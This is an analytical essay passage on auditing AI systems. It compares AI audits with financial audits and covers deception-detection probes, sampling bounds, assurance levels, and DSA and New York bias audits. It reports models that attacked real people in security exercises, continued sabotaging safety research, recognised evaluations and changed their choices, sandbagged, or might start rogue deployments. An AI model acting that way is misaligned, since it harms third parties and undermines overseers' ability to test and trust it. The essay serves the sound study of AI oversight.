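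If Cammarata is right, today's models are opaque only because people have not yet studied them properly. An auditor might eventually be able to sample from millions of short descriptions of neurons, much as a multinational's auditor samples from millions of entries. She would still have to work out what the neurons do in combination, and she could not do that by simple addition.

### How much access is worth

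Goyal and colleagues compared how much an auditor gains from more access to a model, more data (queries to the model) and more compute (a larger program of her own to analyse the results). They trained such programs, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the access, data and compute.

In the fairness audit, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More data cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More compute cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap can be estimated from the model's predictions without looking at its internals.

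Access mattered most for detecting manipulation. In this test, the auditor submitted an input, and a dishonest developer might return the model's response to a different one. The researchers scored each probe by how often it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. Probes given the activations from every layer of the model averaged about 0.7. A developer can swap one answer for another more easily than it can fake all the activations that should accompany it. Wirecard's auditors were in a similar position to a probe given only the final prediction, because they had only a letter stating a balance.

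In the last audit, the researchers instructed four large language models to deceive in some conversations and tested whether the probes could detect the lies. The scores below are averages.

| Conversations available to the auditor | Without any hidden layer | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A hidden layer is one stage of the calculation between question and answer. The probe did slightly better with one layer and 100 conversations than with no layers and 3,000 conversations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to its score. A company that refuses to open its whole model might still agree to show one layer, and the auditor would lose little for this purpose.

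The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, two of the probes did no better than guessing. More training data slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

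An auditor with such a probe could easily become comfortable for a poor reason. The 0.99 comes from lies somebody told the model to tell, and she is presumably worried about lies nobody asked for. Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources, and they used small models for two of the audits, so the figures don't indicate what an auditor would achieve on a leading commercial model. The figures do show that the access she needs depends on her question.

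### Records and interviews

From a developer's records, an auditor can learn which text it used to train a model, which behaviour it rewarded and what happened in earlier tests. This helps her decide where to look for problems. For example, if the developer rewarded a model for passing software tests, she might check whether it had learned to cheat on them. However, the records show what the developer tried to teach the model, and it may have learned something else. The records may also lack detail, since Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

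Records can also be incomplete, like Marlow's stock list. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a set-up mistake gave them one. To find such cases, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out some transcripts it should have covered. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

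Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is much better evidence than the July search gave. The evidence is strongest for the misconduct the company was looking for, because a break-in over the internet tends to leave an address in the transcript. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it reviewed.

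In interviews, staff can tell an auditor which tests they dropped for lack of time and which results still bother them. They may be guarded or wrong, as they may at any company. The people who trained a model may also not know how it would behave in a situation none of them has tried, so an auditor could get an honest answer from every one of them and still not find out. Nadia seldom met this limit at Marlow, where the finance director would know whether he had invented a sale.

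A company's written statements have the same limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment, meaning tendencies that the developer did not intend, throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. The company lists as one limitation of this argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An auditor can hold managers to a statement about what they know, but this statement is about something they admit they may not know.

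She could also question the model itself, but a test by UK AISI in July 2026 gives reason to discount its replies. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

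### Thirty thousand clean answers

The remaining method, and the oldest, is to test a sample. Suppose a company asks Nadia to audit Tolley, an invented AI assistant that answers 10 million questions a day. She wants to know how often it gives a dangerous answer, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. She picks 30,000 users' questions at random, puts them to Tolley and finds no dangerous answers. Using the same arithmetic as for Marlow's invoices, she can be 95 per cent confident that Tolley answers no more than about 1 in 10,000 questions dangerously.

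That bound is far tighter than any she had at Marlow, but it still allows 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, she would need 30 million tests without a dangerous answer, which is as many questions as Tolley answers in three days. Somebody would also have to judge each answer correctly.

Another advantage of Marlow's invoices was that they all existed when she took her sample. Nearly all the answers Tolley's users will rely on do not exist yet. The company may change the model next month, and then her 30,000 answers would come from a product it no longer offers. The questions can change as well. People seeking dangerous answers ask different questions from ordinary users, so a random sample of ordinary questions cannot put an upper limit on how often they succeed.

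Testers looking for rare behaviour usually have to invent the situations in which it might occur. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged the research of its own accord. Because the scenarios were not a random sample of real research tasks, this result does not put an upper limit on the rate of sabotage in real work. Even with a random sample, one clean run through all 297 would only bound that rate at about 1 per cent.

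A second test of the same models found some sabotage. UK AISI gave each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, two older models 3 and 4 per cent, and Opus 4.7 never. The first test alone would have given a tester no reason to distinguish between these models. All of them could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

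### When a model suspects a test

A model may answer differently if it recognises a test, whereas an invoice stays the same when Nadia picks it up. Models now commonly recognise some kinds of tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

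Suppose Tolley recognises 96 per cent of Nadia's tests and would never fail a test it recognised, whatever it does in ordinary use. Then only the other 4 per cent, or 1,200 tests, could have revealed a failure. Dividing three by 1,200 gives a bound of 1 in 400, which allows 25,000 dangerous answers a day instead of 1,000. In general, if Tolley recognises a share r of n tests, the bound is about 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)).

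| Share of 30,000 tests recognised | Tests that could reveal a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 96% | 1,200 | 1 in 400 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 million |
| All | 0 | None | No limit |

Nadia's file would look the same in every row, with 30,000 clean answers, so she needs another way to estimate the share of tests that Tolley recognised. She also has to assume that the unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use, which may be false if they are mostly short or trivial questions.

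At 96 per cent recognition, she would need 750,000 tests to get back to a bound of 1 in 10,000. Making the tests more realistic may be cheaper. If Tolley recognised 60 per cent of them, 12,000 of her original 30,000 could reveal a failure, ten times as many as before. UK AISI has built a tool on top of a widely used testing framework to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often with the tool than with the framework alone.

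The bound of 1 in 400, however, rests on the pessimistic assumption that a test doesn't count if the model suspects it. The 96 per cent figure measures how often a model suspected a test, not how often it changed its behaviour. A person who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may still serve the customer as usual. If Tolley does the same, all 30,000 tests count and the bound is still 1 in 10,000. The 96 per cent figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which may look more artificial than a real user's question about medicine.

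Evidence on changed behaviour is much more limited. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored them. In 43 per cent, the judge found that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. If 43 per cent of Nadia's tests were uninformative, the bound would be about 1 in 5,700. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little or nothing about how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

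A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the July security exercise, Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the exercise, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, when they were real, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. They recommend that evaluators count such a failure as important evidence rather than dismiss it because the model thought nothing was real.

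## What an opinion on an AI system can say

After 30,000 tests without a dangerous answer, Tolley's developer asks Nadia for a signed sentence that hospitals and insurers can rely on. She could word it in several ways, each committing her to something different.

### Four opinions on Tolley

| Opinion | Evidence Nadia needs | What she assumes | What would make it false | After the model changes |
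|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The developer followed its stated release procedure for version 5." | The procedure, dated test results and approvals, and some tests she repeats herself | The records are genuine | A required test that nobody ran, or an approval given before the results came in | Still true of version 5, but no guide to version 6 |
| "Nothing came to our attention in testing to suggest that version 5 gives dangerous answers." | A record of her tests and their results | The tests could have exposed a problem | Only a problem that she saw and left out | Still true, but no guide to version 6 |
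| "With 95 per cent confidence, version 5 answers no more than 1 in 10,000 of ordinary users' questions dangerously." | 30,000 clean answers to a random sample of those questions | The judges recognise a dangerous answer, and Tolley treats her tests like real questions | A true rate above 1 in 10,000 | Lapses until she tests again |
| "Tolley is safe." | An agreed meaning of "safe", then evidence on every harm and use it covers | She has thought of every way Tolley could cause harm | One serious injury on a strict reading, and perhaps nothing on a loose one | Lapses, as it also would if people found new uses for Tolley |

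Nadia already has the skills to sign the opinion on the release procedure, because it concerns dates, approvals and test records. But this is control of control again, so the opinion could be true of an assistant that recommends fatal doses. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method that examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They regard each kind of evidence as incomplete and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

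The procedure also has to be specific enough that staff could break it. Almost any release complies with a requirement to "consider the test results before release". If the procedure instead requires staff to stop the release when more than three of 1,000 test answers are dangerous, Nadia can check whether they followed it.

An auditor's opinion that nothing came to her attention is, like an accountant's review, only as good as the tests behind it. Suppose one assistant in five has a serious hidden fault. If her tests would expose such a fault 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that Tolley has one from 20 per cent to about 5. If they would expose it only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 19 per cent, yet she could sign the same opinion in both cases. She could estimate the detection rate by asking the developer to retrain ten copies of Tolley with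 hidden faults and counting how many she finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arose in training, but readers would still learn much more from knowing that she found eight of the ten than from knowing only that she found nothing in Tolley.

Of the four opinions, only the one on the failure rate gives a hospital a number to use, but it also depends on the most assumptions. If the pharmacists who judge the answers miss one dangerous answer in five, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. If Tolley recognises tests and behaves better in them, the bound rises much further.

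This opinion can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Suppose one question in 100,000 comes from someone looking for a lethal dose, and Tolley gives dangerous answers to a fifth of these questions. That makes 20 dangerous answers a day. If a trick for getting such answers spreads online and the share of these questions rises to one in 1,000, Tolley will give 2,000 dangerous answers a day, twice the limit in Nadia's opinion. The opinion could also become outdated if the developer changed Tolley's instructions, filters or tools, even if the weights stayed the same.

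After an update, Nadia can ask the new version the same 30,000 questions, as long as the developer has not since trained Tolley on them. If only 600 answers differ in a way that matters, the pharmacists need to judge only those.

Marlow's accounts had a framework that defined what counted as an error, but the word "safe" has none. Someone could supply one, for example by defining a safe assistant as one that gives at most one dangerous answer a year. Tolley answers about 3.65 billion questions a year, so Nadia would need about 11 billion tests without a dangerous answer to support that claim at 95 per cent confidence. She could then give an opinion on the failure rate to a very demanding standard, but she would still know nothing about harms that the definition left out, such as users' growing dependence on Tolley for company.

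### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked and how far she relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the demand for them but also know what the work involves. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

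| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Questions to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal papers | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | All models' internals, and authority to examine anything | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections |
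| Company's statements | Auditor mostly accepts them | Auditor uses them as a guide but relies mainly on direct evidence | Auditor checks every important one | Auditor allows for determined cheating |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff ignore | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs |
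| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any concealment | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties, or compromised hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |
| Sample conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company has kept to agreed limits on retraining the model for dangerous uses |

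The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is a "nothing came to our attention" opinion, and the one for AAL-2 is an opinion on procedure. The sample conclusions for the two highest levels concern what the company did with its computers. None of these conclusions gives a failure rate or calls a system safe. As the levels rise, the auditor mainly becomes more certain that the company is not deceiving her. If EY had worked at something like AAL-4, it would very probably have discovered that Wirecard's money was missing. An auditor at the same level could establish that Tolley's developer had told her everything it knew, but she might still not know what Tolley does when it does not suspect a test.

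Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the model itself. At AAL-2, auditors would look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and AAL-3 adds extensive research on the model's internals. But even at AAL-3, they list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties.

They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the risk. Tolley's public version may refuse to discuss lethal doses while the developer's staff use an internal version without the filters. Someone reading a sound opinion on the public version would get no warning about the internal one.

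They argue that opinions at any level should lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model, its filters or the way customers reach it. Accountants roughly know how large an error must be to matter, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system should void an opinion on it. A developer who makes fifty small changes a month needs to know that threshold.

### Whether auditors have reached AAL-2

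In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first joint report on all four companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before, and describes a process with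 "no established template".

METR's later work at Anthropic came closer still to AAL-2. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR studied only how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is one part of what an AAL-2 audit of the company would cover. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

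There are still no standard methods for auditing AI systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues had wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, which may help with the shortage of auditors but does not settle who should pay them.

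No auditor appears to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit. The forecast was therefore about right on access but too optimistic about standards. Without standards, two auditors could both report "AAL-2" after doing quite different work.

AAL-3 looks further off than early 2027. It requires auditors to have the authority to examine anything, while OpenAI's four outside assessors work within agreed scopes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditors, and that an oversight body read their unredacted reports and inspect their work.

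### Audits of large platforms in Europe

Auditors already sign opinions on systems that include algorithms, because European law requires it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, such as explaining how they recommend content and telling users why they removed a post. Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analyses reports on nineteen of these services. It traces the demand for such checks to doubts about the data that platforms publish about themselves.

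The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the detailed rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, the auditor must have a reasonable level of assurance before giving either of the positive conclusions. Accountants give the same level of assurance on company accounts, and it is well above the limited assurance of AAL-1. The auditor can give it because most duties are narrow. For example, she can check a platform's notices and records to see whether it tells users how to appeal.

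Auditors published opinions on 23 platforms and search engines in late 2025, and Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that 19 were negative. According to KPMG, which carries out such audits itself, the only fully positive opinion was on Stripchat, a pornographic video site, and the only one that was positive with comments was on Snapchat. KPMG treats Facebook and Instagram separately. In the first round, a year earlier, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions.

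A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails thirty. According to KPMG, platforms most often failed the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they have reported and to tell them how to challenge those decisions, with a negative conclusion in 43 per cent of the second-round reports. That is a real failing, but a reader who saw only "negative" might think the auditor had found the recommendation algorithm harmful. Stripchat's positive opinion shows that it met the duties the auditor examined, not that it is safer than Wikipedia.

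The benchmarks are weaker than the assurance level suggests. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) draws attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. If a platform promises to answer complaints "in a timely manner" and defines timely as three weeks, its auditor can be highly confident that it met a standard of little use to the person complaining. The rules let an auditor give a positive conclusion and still comment on the benchmark. The social network X received a "positive with comments" on its duty to give information about bodies that settle disputes out of court. X reported that no measures were necessary because the auditor had acknowledged its "defined processes" for meeting the duty. This is again an opinion on procedure, and the reader has to notice that.

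The managers' own claims also shape these reports. In a list that Google (2024) attached to YouTube's first report, its managers classed each duty as fully or partly met. The label for a partly met duty was "negative – except for", which resembles an accountant's qualified opinion.

Auditors have also declined to conclude, and KPMG (2025) lists disclaimers of opinion among the results in the audit reports. Article 37 does not include a disclaimer among its opinions, but Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* sets out that an auditor who cannot audit something must explain why. The preamble to the rules, on EUR-Lex, describes audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators. The European Commission also asks platforms for information directly. KPMG counts 58 such requests, which led to 15 investigations. Three of those had ended,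 two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less evidence. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary.

The central figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent, and the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.4 complies once the audit is complete and the summary is public.

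The auditor can calculate this figure even if the tool is too opaque to understand. But the figure covers little of what an applicant might mean by fair. A tool that picked people at random would score close to 1 and be useless for hiring. An auditor could also follow the law exactly and never learn that the tool rejects people over fifty, because the required calculation leaves out age.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that the law's wording gives employers wide discretion to decide that their tool falls outside it. It also cites research showing that an audit could satisfy the law without fully assessing bias.

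### DNA software that met the standard

Jin and colleagues studied this problem in American forensic laboratories. A crime-scene sample often contains DNA from several people, and laboratories use software to interpret it. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of one million means the data are a million times as probable if the suspect contributed as if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

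Before using such software in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on its own samples, partly to find the range within which it performs acceptably. If the tests cover DNA mixtures from up to three people, for example, a five-person mixture falls outside the range. At least two federal courts have excluded results for reasons like this. ASB 018, a 2020 standard, sets requirements for the tests. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, but an accountant would not call them independent, because the laboratory is checking software it wants to use.

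They analysed five public reports and judged that all five could count as compliant with the standard. But when they compared the reports with the aims in the standard's text and factsheet, they found shortfalls at every stage, from the scope of the audit to the way the laboratory reported it.

| What the standard aimed for | What the reports showed |
|---|---|
| Tests of the whole system, including the people who use it | Mostly tests of the software's performance |
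| Limits on use, based on the failures found | Errors that the laboratories did not describe as failures, and no such limits |
| Enough detail for outsiders to evaluate the work | Missing details that outsiders would need to check the claims |

They attribute these gaps to the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined and calls for laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. The analyst's role matters because the result depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. If a laboratory tests the software only with the right number, it doesn't learn what happens when that estimate is wrong.

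Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and a laboratory may have run tests that it left out of its report. But one compliant and unsatisfactory audit shows that compliance does not guarantee what the standard's developers wanted. Similarly, an AI developer could comply with a procedure that required it to "consider" the results of dangerous-capability tests without achieving what the procedure was meant to achieve.

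### The case for disclaiming

Suppose a hospital asks Nadia for an opinion on whether Tolley is safe. One plainly material question is how Tolley behaves when it does not suspect a test. If Tolley recognises most tests and no tool can reliably reveal what it would otherwise have done, she cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to answer that question. The gap is pervasive because it affects everything the hospital might use Tolley for, so under the accountants' rule she has to disclaim an opinion.

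In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control, and a good score may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the test. Cotra thinks outsiders should for now investigate particular questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view. An auditor who signs an overall verdict asks readers to trust her judgement on questions that specialists still dispute.

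The reason evidence is missing should affect what Nadia writes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, which means counting the refusal against the company. That seems right if the developer has the test logs and will not show them, but it would be unfair if the developer has handed over everything and nobody can read the answer from the weights. A disclaimer should make clear which of these happened.

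### The case for a narrower opinion

Nadia could have declined the question that led to her disclaimer. She cannot support "Tolley is safe", but she may have good evidence that the developer followed its release procedure, and perhaps that ordinary users rarely get a dangerous answer. If she disclaims everything, the hospital cannot tell Tolley from an assistant nobody has tested. That would benefit careless developers and give careful ones less reason to pay for an audit.

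METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outsider can give an opinion on an AI system's risks without declaring it safe. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It warned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use.

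In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Readers would not have learned from a bare disclaimer that the risk looked low or that Anthropic had argued its case badly.

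Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on what the narrow opinion leaves out. When Marlow's auditor could not count the stock in the northern warehouse, a bank could look up the recorded value of that stock and estimate the worst case. A hospital cannot make a similar estimate if the opinion on Tolley excludes how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, because that exception may cover nearly all of Tolley's real work. An honest auditor would refuse to give an opinion on safety and offer the narrower opinion as a separate product with a different name.

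In accounting, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Otherwise readers might remember the favourable part and forget the disclaimer.

### How a narrow claim becomes a broad one

Suppose Nadia signs this sentence: "With 95 per cent confidence, version 5 answers no more than 1 in 10,000 of ordinary users' questions dangerously." The developer shortens it on its website to "independent auditors found that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are dangerous", which drops the version and the kind of user. A hospital clerk then ticks a box marked "Safety audit passed?" on a purchasing form. By then the hospital is running version 7 for patients on a psychiatric ward, who are not ordinary users. The hospital now has an opinion that Nadia never gave, although nobody has lied.

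In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a judge had to decide whether a jury should see results from DNA software. The court found that the software complied with relevant standards from several sources, including the publisher of ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the results. Jin and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that a court may check only that a standard exists. A judge who does that takes a laboratory's compliance to mean that its result is reliable, although a laboratory can meet ASB 018 without finding out where its software fails.

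A reader can misread an opinion even when the auditor puts the reservation next to the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds in the same sentence that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who want reassurance or alarm will quote only the half that suits them.

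This is the expectations gap, and it is harder for an AI auditor to close because readers of company accounts have had generations to get used to auditors' wording. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance. That helps people who open the report, but not the clerk with the purchasing form. Nadia could put the version, the users and an expiry date in the opinion itself, and use her contract to forbid the developer from quoting the opinion without them. She could also show a draft to twenty hospital buyers and ask whether it covers a patient who is looking for a lethal dose. If half of them think it does, she should rewrite it before she signs.
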